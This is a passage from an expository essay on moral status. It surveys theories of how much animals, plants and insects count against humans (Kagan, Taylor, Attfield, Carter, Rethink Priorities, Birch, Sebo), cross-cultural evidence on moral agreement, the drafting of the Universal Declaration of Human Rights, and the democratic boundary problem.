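He responds to this last problem by arguing that moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and motivation. Nobody could use a rule with hundreds of levels of moral status, so he expects about six at most, with all ordinary adults on the same one. As an illustration, he suggests that dolphins and great apes might come below persons, followed by dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish and most birds, and finally insects. The proposal gives ordinary adults equal status, but that equality depends partly on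 people being bad at measuring one another's minds.

Kagan concedes that he infers hierarchy from verdicts that seem right to him rather than from any deeper moral theory, so a person with different intuitions about the mouse has less reason to accept it. But Karl could not use hierarchy to excuse everything people do to animals. Kagan calls our treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and thinks they count for far more than most people acknowledge.

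### Taylor's rules for conflicts

Taylor could not rank species, because he held that humans are not superior to other organisms. In *Respect for Nature*, he ranked interests instead. A basic interest is roughly one that a being needs to satisfy in order to live and stay healthy, and human basic interests also include things like liberty. He gave five principles for conflicts between people and wild organisms:

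1. **Self-defence.** People may kill organisms that threaten their lives or health if they have no reasonable way to avoid the danger.
2. **Proportionality.** People must give up a non-basic interest that harms other organisms' basic interests if pursuing it is incompatible with respect for nature. Taylor's examples include carving ivory and fishing for fun.
3. **Minimum wrong.** Other non-basic projects, such as libraries, airports and hydroelectric dams, also destroy habitats. People may go ahead if even those who respect nature would consider the project too valuable to give up, and if they choose the way of doing it that involves the least wrong to other organisms.
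4. **Distributive justice.** When basic interests conflict on both sides, each side should get a fair share, for example through permanent wilderness areas. People who would otherwise starve may hunt.
5. **Restitutive justice.** People who harm organisms under the third or fourth principle owe compensation, such as restoring a habitat elsewhere.

These rules can be applied without choosing a value for *w*. They forbid Karl's fishing whether or not a trout feels the hook, because the trout has a basic interest in staying alive and Karl could spend the afternoon doing something else. They might allow the dam, though ordinary human ethics would have to address the harm to people downstream.

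The priority of basic interests over trivial ones follows fairly naturally from Taylor's belief in equal worth, but the permission to build libraries does not. We would never let a town kill innocent people to build a library, however much its residents wanted one, so it is hard to see how the organisms on the site can have the same worth as people. The third principle also depends on what people who respect nature would refuse to give up, and they might disagree about that.

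### Attfield's ranking and Carter's alternative

The British philosopher Robin Attfield also counts every living thing, but not equally, and holds that the right act or practice is the one with the best overall results. This theory is called inegalitarian biocentric consequentialism. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*, calls it the most impressive environmental ethic of its kind and then tries to refute it.

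Attfield holds that a being's good is the development of the capacities of its kind. An oak can grow and reproduce, a trout can also move and perceive, and a human can also reason and live autonomously. More sophisticated capacities take precedence over simpler ones, but only when both are at stake. Being human does not in itself give someone priority. Karl probably wouldn't lose his autonomy by giving up an afternoon of fishing, so this ranking may not help him much.

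Attfield counts the good of possible beings as well as actual ones, and he thinks that developing everybody's capacities a little usually produces more value than developing a few people's capacities a lot. Carter objects by imagining a planet that could feed either 1 billion people well or 25 billion people badly. The 25 billion would survive, but malnutrition would stunt their minds. Carter argues that these views commit Attfield to preferring the larger population, even if it drives many rare plants and animals to extinction, because even slightly developed reasoning takes precedence over anything a plant can do.

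Attfield replies that overpopulation would damage the ecosystems that people need, and that an extinct species loses all its future generations. Carter thinks that even if these replies give the right verdict for Earth, they give it for the wrong reason, because the verdict would change on a more resilient planet. Attfield also says that sophisticated interests take priority only when they are in danger, and that only beings who already exist can have interests in danger. Carter calls this arbitrary, since Attfield counts the simpler interests of possible beings in full.

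Carter would give up the search for a single ranking. He thinks we value human projects, animal welfare, living things and ecosystems separately, and trade them off at changing rates. Someone with three potatoes might swap one for five grapes, demand twenty grapes for the next, and refuse to give up the last for any number of grapes. Similarly, an environmentalist might accept some damage to a forest for a hospital but refuse to lose the last forest for any number of hospitals.

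In a second invented dam example, residents rank the options by how well each satisfies human values (*H*) and ecological values (*E*). One resident uses *H* × *E*. Another cares more about people and uses *H*² × *E*.

| Option | *H* | *E* | *H* × *E* | *H*² × *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dam | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Small dam | 13 | 8 | 104 | 1,352 |
| Large dam | 20 | 4 | 80 | 1,600 |

Both residents care about people and nature, and neither would ever let *E* fall to 0, but the first should choose the small dam and the second the large one. Carter shows that a person with several values can still reach a definite answer, which many philosophers had doubted. He says that the best available option is "unmistakeably the right thing to do", but which option is best depends on the person's trade-offs. He denies that we must accept whatever values we have, so he could say that one resident's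 trade-offs are mistaken, though the trade-off diagrams in his paper can't show which resident's.

### Can we measure the weights?

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) tries to replace some of these choices with evidence. The research organization wanted to help donors compare projects for humans with projects for animals. Its researchers assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, a view called hedonism. They also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, which sets *s* at 1 and leaves only *p* and *c* to estimate.

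A *welfare range* is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for about 100 traits that might go with stronger feelings. One trait was the ability to stop a learned behaviour when it no longer brings a reward. They combined the results in several models and ran simulations to see how much the estimates varied. They then adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, and for the probability that each species feels anything at all.

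The table gives some of the results, with the human range set at 1.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The figure for pigs means that a pig's best and worst experiences may be about half as intense as a human's, not that two pigs are worth one person. To compare whole lives, we would also have to consider how long they last. An animal with a range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has one-sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80.

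We use the numbers by measuring a change in an animal's life against its own range. Suppose a hen's range is 0.1, and moving her out of a cage raises her from halfway down the negative part of that range to a quarter of the way down. If the good and bad parts are equally large, a year in the better conditions is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 years of healthy human life, or about nine days. For a million hens, that is 25,000 years of healthy human life.

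The estimates are very uncertain. If we gave all the animals in the first dam example a salmon's weight and measured their gains on a salmon's scale, the total would be −144 at the median estimate and +313 at the 95th percentile. Karl's trout is a close relative of the salmon, and the verdict on his fishing also changes at a weight of 0.2, so he cannot use the estimates to decide whether to stop.

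Some of the results look odd, such as bees having a higher median (0.071) than salmon. The researchers also find this implausible, but left it alone because they knew no principled way to correct it. They call all the figures placeholders. A later book from the project, *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024), gives means of 0.44 for pigs and 0.40 for chickens, fairly close to the earlier medians, but 0.27 for shrimp, almost nine times the earlier figure. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) praises the project but thinks many people who use the numbers trust them too much.

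The figures depend on assumptions as well as data. A person who rejects hedonism may think that friendship and achievement make a human life better in ways that no measure of feeling can capture. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting hedonism would reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds and not much more, because feelings matter on almost any theory of welfare. Kagan would multiply every figure by a number below 1 to reflect the animal's lower moral status. Rethink Priorities replies that a hierarchy of status is very hard to defend. That may be true, but the traits of pigs and shrimp are not evidence for or against such a hierarchy.

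Adding up welfare also requires a scale that measures how much better one condition is than another. Fischer explains in *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025) that vets and welfare scientists usually only grade animals' conditions from better to worse. These grades are enough to decide which farm needs an inspection, but not whether a small improvement for a million hens is worth more than a large one for a thousand pigs.

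Economists have begun to turn these grades into numbers. One index scores an animal from 0 to 4 on each of five kinds of deprivation, adds the scores, divides by 15 and subtracts the result from 1. An animal with no problems gets 1, and an animal with severe problems of every kind gets 0. A one-grade improvement counts the same whether the animal's problems were moderate or very severe. Fischer accepts that such assumptions are contentious, but he would rather welfare scientists improve the numbers than governments leave animals out.

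Asking people what they would pay to help animals doesn't solve the problem. Fischer cites a study in which people offered very similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. An analyst who used those answers would value the last 180,000 birds at almost nothing.

### Beings that may or may not feel

An animal's weight also depends on *p*, and for insects nobody knows whether *p* is close to 0 or 1. Birch, who criticized Korsgaard's argument about animals, proposes a way to make policy without settling that question. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) examines Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) and Sebo's *The Moral Circle*.

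Birch begins with a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable moral view accepts. He calls a being a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough about the being to design precautions. All adult vertebrates qualify, along with octopuses, many crustaceans and adult insects. Spiders, snails and insect larvae do not yet qualify, but he wants scientists to study them as a priority.

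Anyone who might make a sentience candidate suffer has to consider what precautions would be proportionate. Birch would leave that judgement to informed and inclusive democratic bodies, such as citizens' panels. The philosopher DeGrazia, who also works on animal ethics, observes that Birch himself regards sentience as fundamentally important but tries to stay neutral among reasonable moral views.

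Sebo discusses two ways of dealing with uncertainty and does not choose between them. We could multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability, or we could take precautions as if the harm were certain. These methods can lead to different decisions. A 1% chance of losing 500 units is an expected loss of 5, so by the first method it isn't worth giving up 10 units to prevent it, but a cautious person using the second might still do so.

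Multiplication alone can give startling results. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that there is a 10% chance that insects feel, and that an insect that feels has one-millionth of a human's sentience. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so their combined weight is

0.1 × 0.000001 × 10¹⁹ = 10¹²,

or the equivalent of a trillion humans. With about 8 billion people alive, insects outweigh humanity by more than 100 to 1.

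The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed 10% chance that insects feel. At one-millionth of a human's sentience, insects as a group outweigh us unless that chance is below about 1 in 1,250. Rethink Priorities thinks no good argument supports a chance below 1 in 100 for the invertebrates it studied. Its median estimate for an adult black soldier fly is 0.013, which already accounts for the chance that the fly feels nothing. That is 130,000 times the weight used in this calculation.

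The problem also arises for people who believe in rights, even if they refuse to add up interests. *Ethics for a tragic world* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an "insect challenge" to the view that every sentient being has a strong right against harm. If insects are sentient, then on this view ordinary human life violates rights on a vast scale, because farming and driving kill insects. In a more recent paper, Birch draws on Gandhi to argue that insects have no right against harm that is necessary for health or agriculture. That would let farmers protect their crops, but a critic can ask why the same exception does not apply to humans whose deaths would be useful to others.

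### Would this demote humanity?

In their review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Sebo and Birch defend principles with radical implications but recommend only mild reforms. If a runaway trolley will hit either a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, it isn't obvious on these principles that we should save the neighbour. A city such as London kills huge numbers of insects every year, and the reviewers ask why demolishing London wouldn't be a proportionate response, though hardly anybody thinks it would be.

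Sebo gives several reasons for restraint: we have special bonds with other people, we usually know better how to help them, and we can't help anyone for long if we neglect ourselves. He recommends looking for policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), Sebo considers whether a huge population of insects could matter more than a smaller population of humans. He accepts this in principle if the insects would have more happiness in total. But many wild insects die very young, so a larger population might contain more suffering than pleasure, and humans may be needed to look after the insects.

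These are sensible reasons not to abandon London now. Even if insects have most of the world's welfare, we may not know how to improve it. But these reasons depend on our present ignorance, and Sebo allows that humans might one day have a duty to devote most of their resources to other beings. Carter's objection to Attfield applies here too, because the theory protects human interests only as long as the facts happen to favor them.

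Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also ask why Sebo lets people meet their own needs first if those needs are such a small part of the total. They compare his advice to telling a slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. The comparison is harsh, but it fits if human needs are in fact that small a part of the total.

Birch's reasons are more political. He requires precautions to be proportionate, and he expects reasonable people to disagree about which ones are. The reviewers suspect that the panels would protect human interests mainly because humans would sit on them. They also point out that caution can favor humans or animals, since a cautious person may worry more about interfering with people's freedom and livelihoods than about hurting fish.

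The two reviewers agree that common moral principles, combined with recent science, cast doubt on the priority usually given to humans. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve that priority, while the other would rather change any principle that leads to that conclusion.

A person who takes the second course could refuse to add up small interests, so that no number of ants outweighs a neighbour. Or she could follow Kagan and give insects a lower moral status. If each insect has one-millionth of a human's sentience, that status would have to be below about 0.01 for the insects' total to fall below humanity's. The usual reason for lowering it is that humans have more sophisticated minds, but the reviewers note that this would also put humans below any future AI system with a more sophisticated mind than ours. They find it suspiciously convenient to set the last important threshold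 just below ourselves.

### Who sets the probabilities?

Experts would probably have to estimate whether insects feel, but they disagree about what to look for. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates partly because they have a brain structure called the central complex, which he compares to the midbrain of vertebrates. He leaves out larvae because theirs is not fully developed. On many other theories, consciousness depends on how networks of nerve cells are connected, so having one particular structure may be weak evidence that an animal feels. Birch admits that this is a judgement call and that other expert panels could easily disagree.

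He also excludes the view that all living things feel, because he considers it too speculative for policy. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why theories based on the midbrain are not too speculative as well. They suggest that he could, for example, count a species if more than 20% of the relevant academics think there is more than a 20% chance that it feels. The decision would then depend less on one person's judgment, but someone would still have to choose the percentages and decide whether to include philosophers and vets or only neuroscientists.

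Birch's panels would have between 150 and 450 members. In a group that size, few people can speak at length, and most would know little about crab brains. Experts would have to prepare a short list of options, and the reviewers worry that the experts would make many of the important choices in doing so. A panel could include people to speak for animals. But if each species had seats in proportion to its numbers, its degree of sentience and its chance of being sentient, someone would have to set those figures before the first meeting, and insects would have about a hundred representatives for every human one.

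Evidence can improve an estimate of whether a salmon feels. If Ruth thinks the chance is 90% and Karl thinks it is 10%, they can agree on experiments that should bring their estimates closer together. They could not learn from any experiment on an oak how likely it is that being alive is enough to matter. They could still assign a probability, say 5%, but they would then need to know how much an oak matters if biocentrism is true, and Taylor and Attfield give very different answers. A probability also makes sense only if there is a correct answer to be uncertain about, and according to step 3 of the argument against universal morality, no correct answer exists independently of the chooser.

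## Do people across cultures agree about who counts?

Even if no answer about who counts is correct, people everywhere might give the same one. A morality would then be universal in the sense that everyone accepts it. Anthropologists and psychologists have looked for this kind of agreement, and in 1948 governments tried to write some of it down.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

The Oxford researcher Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues think morality consists of rules that help people cooperate. They predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. To test this, they collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies in six parts of the world. Coders recorded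 whether each paragraph presented any of the seven as good or bad.

Of the 962 moral judgments found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Even so, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk record their approval of respecting property.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words and phrases they had listed for each rule, such as "ownership" for property and "mediator" for fairness. They then used a statistical model to predict from the counts whether a human coder would have found the rule. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

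| Rule | Human coders, 60 societies | Computer, same 60 | Computer, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help relatives | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Help your group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Return favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Be brave (for the computer, or generous) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Divide disputed goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respect property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

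The computer usually flagged too many paragraphs. It flagged 579 paragraphs from the first 60 societies for family values, but only 110 of these were among the 138 that human coders had picked out. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error should be about the same everywhere, so the other 196 societies probably resemble the first 60.

The low figures for fairness don't show that most societies reject it. The human coders counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a quarrel, not general praise for sharing. Anthropologists may also have failed to record rules that everyone in a village took for granted. So there is good evidence that societies rarely condemn these seven kinds of behaviour, but weaker evidence that every society praises all of them.

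### Whom do the rules protect?

Ruth and Karl share a rule against needless harm but disagree about whether it covers trout. Whole societies could likewise share the seven rules but disagree about whom they cover. Curry's coders could record respect for property wherever people condemned stealing, even if only from their own group. They did not record who was allowed to own things, though the sources described large differences, including whether women and children could own property and whether people could own one another. A society that kept slaves could therefore count as an example of respect for property.

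When Alfano and colleagues checked some of the paragraphs by hand, they found several kinds of theft that people admired. Bedouin considered stealing an enemy's cattle "an exploit to be proud of". On the island of Wogeo, near New Guinea, relatives of young men who stole vegetables from another village treated the theft as a good joke and proof of bravery.

The three researchers read these cases as conflicts between two rules, in which bravery takes priority over property. That fits a report from Greece, where even the victims admired an animal thief whom nobody had caught. Another natural explanation of the Bedouin case is that the rule against theft did not protect enemies. If so, the Bedouin and their enemies could have agreed completely that stealing is wrong while taking each other's cattle.

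Curry's theory gives some reason to expect this. Rules that help people cooperate will mainly protect those they cooperate with, and a trout can't return a favour or help with a hunt. But cooperation doesn't explain every limit people place on harm. Critics of the theory point to the prohibition on killing cows in India, which many Hindus observe even when it leaves them with less food.

### Where people place animals, plants and murderers

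To find out whom people include, psychologists have to ask about particular beings. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, developed the Moral Expansiveness Scale for this. Participants place 30 entities (people, animals, plants and natural places) in a set of nested circles. Each entity scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the next, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside, so the total runs from 0 to 90.

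In the first study, 117 Americans recruited online scored 44 on average. They put family and friends first, followed by members of their own group, people they revered, stigmatized people and outsiders. Intelligent animals came next, then natural places, simpler animals and plants. Villains, such as murderers, came last. So most participants did not rank someone highly just for being human.

A low place on the scale may not mean low moral status. In the instructions, the inner circle is for beings whose treatment the participant feels personally responsible for. A mother could put her own son there and a stranger's son further out because each boy has his own parents to look after him, while believing that both matter equally. The scale therefore measures a mixture of how much the participant thinks a being matters and how much she thinks she owes it.

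Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave the scale to 6,665 people in 36 countries for *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023). The average score was 46, almost the same as in the American study. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two people from the same country would differ by about 15 points on average, while the averages of two countries would differ by about 3.

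This suggests that disagreements like Ruth and Karl's occur mostly within societies, and that "Western" or "Asian" views about who counts explain little of them. But the participants came from universities, had an average age of under 22, and lived disproportionately in richer countries. Students in Lima and Seoul may resemble each other more than they resemble farmers in their own countries. People who trusted others more had slightly larger moral circles, though the researchers can't tell whether trust widens the circle or the reverse.

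The total also doesn't show which beings a person includes. Suppose Ana puts every human except the villains in the inner circle and leaves everything else outside. Ben puts his family and all the animals, plants and natural places in the inner circle and leaves every other human outside. Both score 45. Most real people are less extreme, but Kirkland and colleagues cite research showing that some people give animals and ecosystems more moral worth than human outsiders. Two countries with the same average could therefore disagree sharply about whom to protect.

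### Humans before pets

The largest study of moral preferences, the Moral Machine experiment, addressed a narrower question. Edmond Awad and his colleagues showed website visitors a self-driving car that had to hit one of two groups, and asked which it should spare. The groups differed in size, age and other respects, and some included dogs or cats. According to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, 1.3 million people in 233 countries and territories took part, but only 51,122 of them answered all 13 dilemmas and met that paper's other conditions.

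*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists nine preferences that people around the world shared. The preference for saving humans over animals was the strongest, ahead of those for saving more lives and saving the young. Awad's team also found three clusters of countries that weighted these preferences differently. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the southern cluster than in the other two. The southern cluster includes much of Latin America and some countries with French influence.

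This is probably the best evidence of worldwide agreement on a question of priority, but it is weaker evidence about who counts. Someone who gives a dog half the weight of a person and someone who gives it no weight would both hit one dog to save one person. The participants were also volunteers with internet access, and the only animals they saw were pets, so their answers provide little evidence about whether people think animals such as trout count, and none about rivers.

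Other large studies have also found that judgments follow a similar order across cultures but differ in strength. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The order of acceptability was the same in every country, but the strength of the preferences varied substantially. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which covers ordinary behaviour in 90 societies, people largely agreed on which acts were vulgar or inconsiderate but differed over how much that mattered.

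People who rank groups in the same order of moral importance can still reach opposite verdicts, as the residents who gave animals weights of 0.3 and 0.1 did in the invented dam example.

The psychologist Lucius Caviola reports in *The Psychology of Speciesism* that beliefs about intelligence and suffering explain only a small part of why people put humans first. McMahan's students always pointed to mental abilities, but Caviola's participants preferred to help a human with a severe mental disability rather than a chimpanzee, even when they thought the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. They also preferred dogs to pigs while rating the two as about equally intelligent and sensitive.

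People may therefore agree on a ranking without agreeing on, or even knowing, the reason for it. Caviola also found that participants who favoured their own species more strongly tended to score higher on racism and sexism. He thinks this could lead us to question the preference for humans, but he calls the findings "purely descriptive". The correlation does not show that the preference is wrong. Someone who opposes racism because it mistreats *people* can favour humans over other animals without contradiction.

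### Has the circle widened over time?

Even if people disagree now, they might be moving towards the same answer. The Irish historian William Lecky suggested something like this in *History of European Morals* (1869). He described benevolence as starting with the family, then spreading to a class, a nation, a group of nations and all humanity, and finally affecting how people treat animals.

Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* that concern for others began as a biological tendency to help relatives and members of one's group, and that reasoning then extended it. When a person has to defend her conduct to her tribe, "because it benefits me" won't persuade them, so she has to give reasons that don't depend on who she is. Once she thinks this way, it is hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within the tribe. Singer concluded that moral concern can justifiably stop expanding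 only when it includes everyone whose welfare we can affect.

Some evidence supports the historical part of this story. Most countries once permitted slavery, and now all of them officially forbid it. Kirkland and colleagues repeat the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that deaths by violence in Europe fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the Middle Ages to the twentieth century. But a fall in killing is only indirect evidence about the moral circle, because stronger courts and police can reduce killing without making people care more about strangers.

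Other changes have narrowed the circle of those who count. Many societies used to include gods, dead ancestors and sacred animals, but most of their descendants no longer do. A modern atheist will say that gods and ancestors dropped out because people learned that they don't exist or can't be harmed, which would be a correction of the facts. That explanation doesn't work for animals. People may now believe that hens count, but their conduct hardly reflects it. They pass laws against cruelty and also raise tens of billions of animals a year for food, many in conditions that weren't possible two centuries ago.

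The Māori of the Whanganui had regarded the Whanganui River as an ancestor and a living whole for centuries, a view that New Zealand's colonial government pushed aside. The law began to move towards that view in 2012, when the government first agreed to recognize the river as a legal person. Crimston and colleagues give this recognition as an example of expanding moral boundaries, but from the Māori side the moral circle did not widen, because it already included the river.

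This example is a problem for the idea of a single circle that grows outwards from the family, because a person can care about a river before caring about foreigners, as Ben did on the questionnaire. Even if every society had widened its concern in the order Lecky described, that would not show that the end result is correct. To show that, Singer needs his argument about reasons, which faces the same difficulty as Hare's theory, because Karl can give impartial reasons to every human being without giving any to a trout.

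### Do children begin with a wider circle?

In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) review experiments, mostly with children between five and ten, and argue that children's moral concern narrows in some respects as they grow up. Many psychologists have described the opposite pattern, in which children first care about their families and later learn by reasoning that strangers matter too.

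In one experiment, children in five countries heard about a child who had fallen over or was hungry, and about a bystander who was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. In every country, the youngest children said that every bystander had to help. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan generally still included friends and strangers, and those in Uganda were even more likely to include them than younger children were.

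Researchers asked American children and adults whether they would save people or animals from death. Children tended to save two dogs or ten pigs over one person, while adults tended to save the person even over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. If the weights of individual animals simply add up, the children gave a dog more than 0.5 of a person's weight and a pig more than 0.1, while the adults gave both less than 0.01. Some of the adults, however, may have refused to add up animals at all. Later studies in Poland and Spain found the same difference between children and adults.

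By contrast, *The developmental origins of moral concern*, an earlier study, reports that moral boundaries widen during childhood, using a measure of how much children care about different beings. The two findings may be compatible, because the whole moral circle could grow while animals move outwards within it. Marshall and colleagues describe research in which children of about four put more animals at the centre of their circle, and children of about ten put more people there.

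The answer also depends on how concern is defined. Marshall and colleagues measure it by whether children think someone is obliged to help or protect others. An eight-year-old who says a stranger doesn't have to help a hungry child may believe that the child matters just as much, but that people are free to choose what they do. Older American children did give that kind of reason. Protecting people is also different from giving them equal standing. The review mentions that the crew of the *Titanic* put women and children in the lifeboats first at a time when American women had no general right to vote.

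Children may learn from the people around them to put humans first, according to one of the review's explanations. This would support the view that children are right about animals and adults teach them otherwise. Another explanation is that children may not yet understand that helping one being can leave less for another. We can't tell from the experiments so far how much of the change with age is better understanding and how much is prejudice, because we would first need to know how much a dog ought to count.

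### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

After the Second World War, the new United Nations set out to write a declaration of rights that belong to every human being. In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent the UN's Commission on Human Rights a statement of concern, written mainly by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits. The board asked how the declaration could apply to everyone if it expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that people develop within a culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. It added that scientists had found no way to rank cultures, and that one society may consider antisocial what another considers a human right.

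Other anthropologists soon objected. Julian Steward asked whether respecting cultural values meant approving of caste in India and racial segregation in the United States. His question raises the problem of who counts *within* a culture. If the anthropologists had asked about the well, upper-caste villagers might have described the village's values differently from the people who could not drink from it.

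The statement was also partly wrong about who would write the declaration. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer at the UN, prepared the first draft, and the French lawyer René Cassin reworked it. Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States chaired the commission. But Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among its most influential members. Chang wanted the text to avoid relying on God or on any one philosophy, and he drew on Confucian ideas in the debate over the first article. Hansa Mehta of India objected to "all men" because she feared some governments would take it literally, and the article now begins with "all human beings". Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile pressed for social and economic rights.

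Defenders of the declaration often cite these delegates in reply to the charge that it is Western. The reply is good but incomplete, because Chang had studied at Columbia and Malik at Harvard, so they were hardly typical of the people of China and Lebanon. But they disagreed with each other about philosophy, which makes their agreement on the text more impressive.

On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 48 votes to none. Eight countries abstained: the Soviet Union and five other communist members, South Africa, and Saudi Arabia. South Africa was building apartheid, which was plainly incompatible with the declaration. The Saudi delegate objected to the articles on marriage and on the freedom to change one's religion. But Pakistan, which also had a Muslim majority, defended the freedom to change religion and voted in favour.

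The UN then had 58 members, only four of them in Africa. Hundreds of millions of people lived in colonies and had no delegate of their own. The declaration's second article explicitly covers them by forbidding any distinction based on the status of the territory a person belongs to, but governments mostly did not consult them. Many of their countries endorsed the declaration after independence. At a conference in Vienna in 1993, 171 states reaffirmed that human rights are universal, and in 1999 the American Anthropological Association adopted a statement supporting human rights.

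The delegates reached agreement partly by leaving difficult questions open. Lebanon proposed protecting life from conception, but the final text says only that "everyone" has the right to life. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a parallel inquiry by the UN's cultural organization, UNESCO, reported that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. But the reason for a right often determines who has it. For example, rights based on the ability to reason would cover different beings from rights based on sentience. The delegates avoided this problem by naming the beings the declaration protects and saying little about why they have rights. The declaration contains no rights for animals or rivers.

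### What would agreement show?

Moral agreement is better evidence when people reach it separately, know the relevant facts and have no shared bias that would explain it. Similarly, if fifty people each add up a restaurant bill and get the same total, they are probably right, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence if they all used the same faulty calculator.

The worldwide preference for saving humans over pets does not meet this standard very well. Every participant in the Moral Machine was human, and so was nearly everyone they loved, so we would expect them to favor humans whether or not that was right. They may still be right. Curry's theory raises a similar doubt about the seven rules. Groups whose members cooperate tend to do better, so the rules could spread without being true. A moral realist can answer that a rule may be both useful and correct, just as good eyesight helps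 an animal survive by letting it see what is there.

Agreement that goes against people's interests is more persuasive. Slave owners had a lot to lose by accepting that slaves were their equals, but the belief spread anyway, helped by former slaves such as Frederick Douglass, who described what slavery had been like. A sceptic can still attribute its spread to wars, economic change and the influence of powerful countries. But few people who have looked closely at the arguments on both sides think the case for slavery was as good as the case against it.

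Disagreement doesn't settle the matter either. As *The Relativistic Car* explains, a universalist holds that if two cultures disagree about whether an act is right, one of them must be mistaken, because the act is either right for both or wrong for both.

Any agreement that surveys find about who counts is also open to doubt because the surveys leave out some of those being judged. A poll about slavery that only slave owners answered might have found near-perfect agreement. The flaw would have been obvious, at least to people who thought that slaves counted. A trout cannot answer the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Biologists can learn which of two tanks it prefers, but humans would still have to decide whether that preference should count.

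## Can a vote decide who counts?

If Oregon's Initiative Petition 28 had reached the ballot, voters would have decided how far the law protects trout. Only people registered to vote in Oregon could have taken part, which would have excluded the trout, Oregon's children, and anglers visiting from Washington State. A vote can settle what the law is, at least until the next vote, but it is less able to settle who counts, because someone has to choose the voters first.

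### The boundary problem

When Oregon gave women the vote in 1912, all the voters who made that decision were men. This could hardly have been otherwise, and the difficulty is general:

1. A vote needs a rule about who may take part.
2. If that rule must also be democratic, people have to vote on it.
3. This earlier vote needs its own rule about who may take part.
4. People would have to vote on that rule too, and so on without end.

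Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Arrhenius traces the modern debate to Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan. Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected the question of who "the people" are. Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory cannot answer that question, because a method for making group decisions needs a group to start with.

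This problem arises in practice in Northern Ireland. An old-style Unionist might want a referendum in the whole United Kingdom, or in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would consider those boundaries arbitrary and want to include the Irish Republic. Both can be sincere democrats, but a referendum will not settle their disagreement about who should vote in it.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people should define itself. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, repeats Dahl's reply that this would make Britain a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. It would also make the American South democratic while it kept black people from voting.

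Arrhenius (2004) said in a footnote to *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that the regress ends once everybody is included, but he later withdrew the claim because nothing guarantees that each earlier vote will include more people than the one after it. "Everybody" also needs a definition, as it did in Hare's theory, because people who say "let everybody vote" usually mean adult humans.

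### Affected, subjected or alike

Most theorists try to stop the regress with a principle about who should have a say. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) describes three. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to all and only the people whom a decision affects. The *all-subjected principle* gives it to those subject to the decision, such as people bound by a law. The *affinity principle* gives it to people who share a nation, a society or a culture.

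Being affected by a decision seems the most natural test of who should have a vote on it. Arrhenius gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear power station that Sweden built across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the decision through their parliament, but much of the harm from a serious accident would have fallen on Danes.

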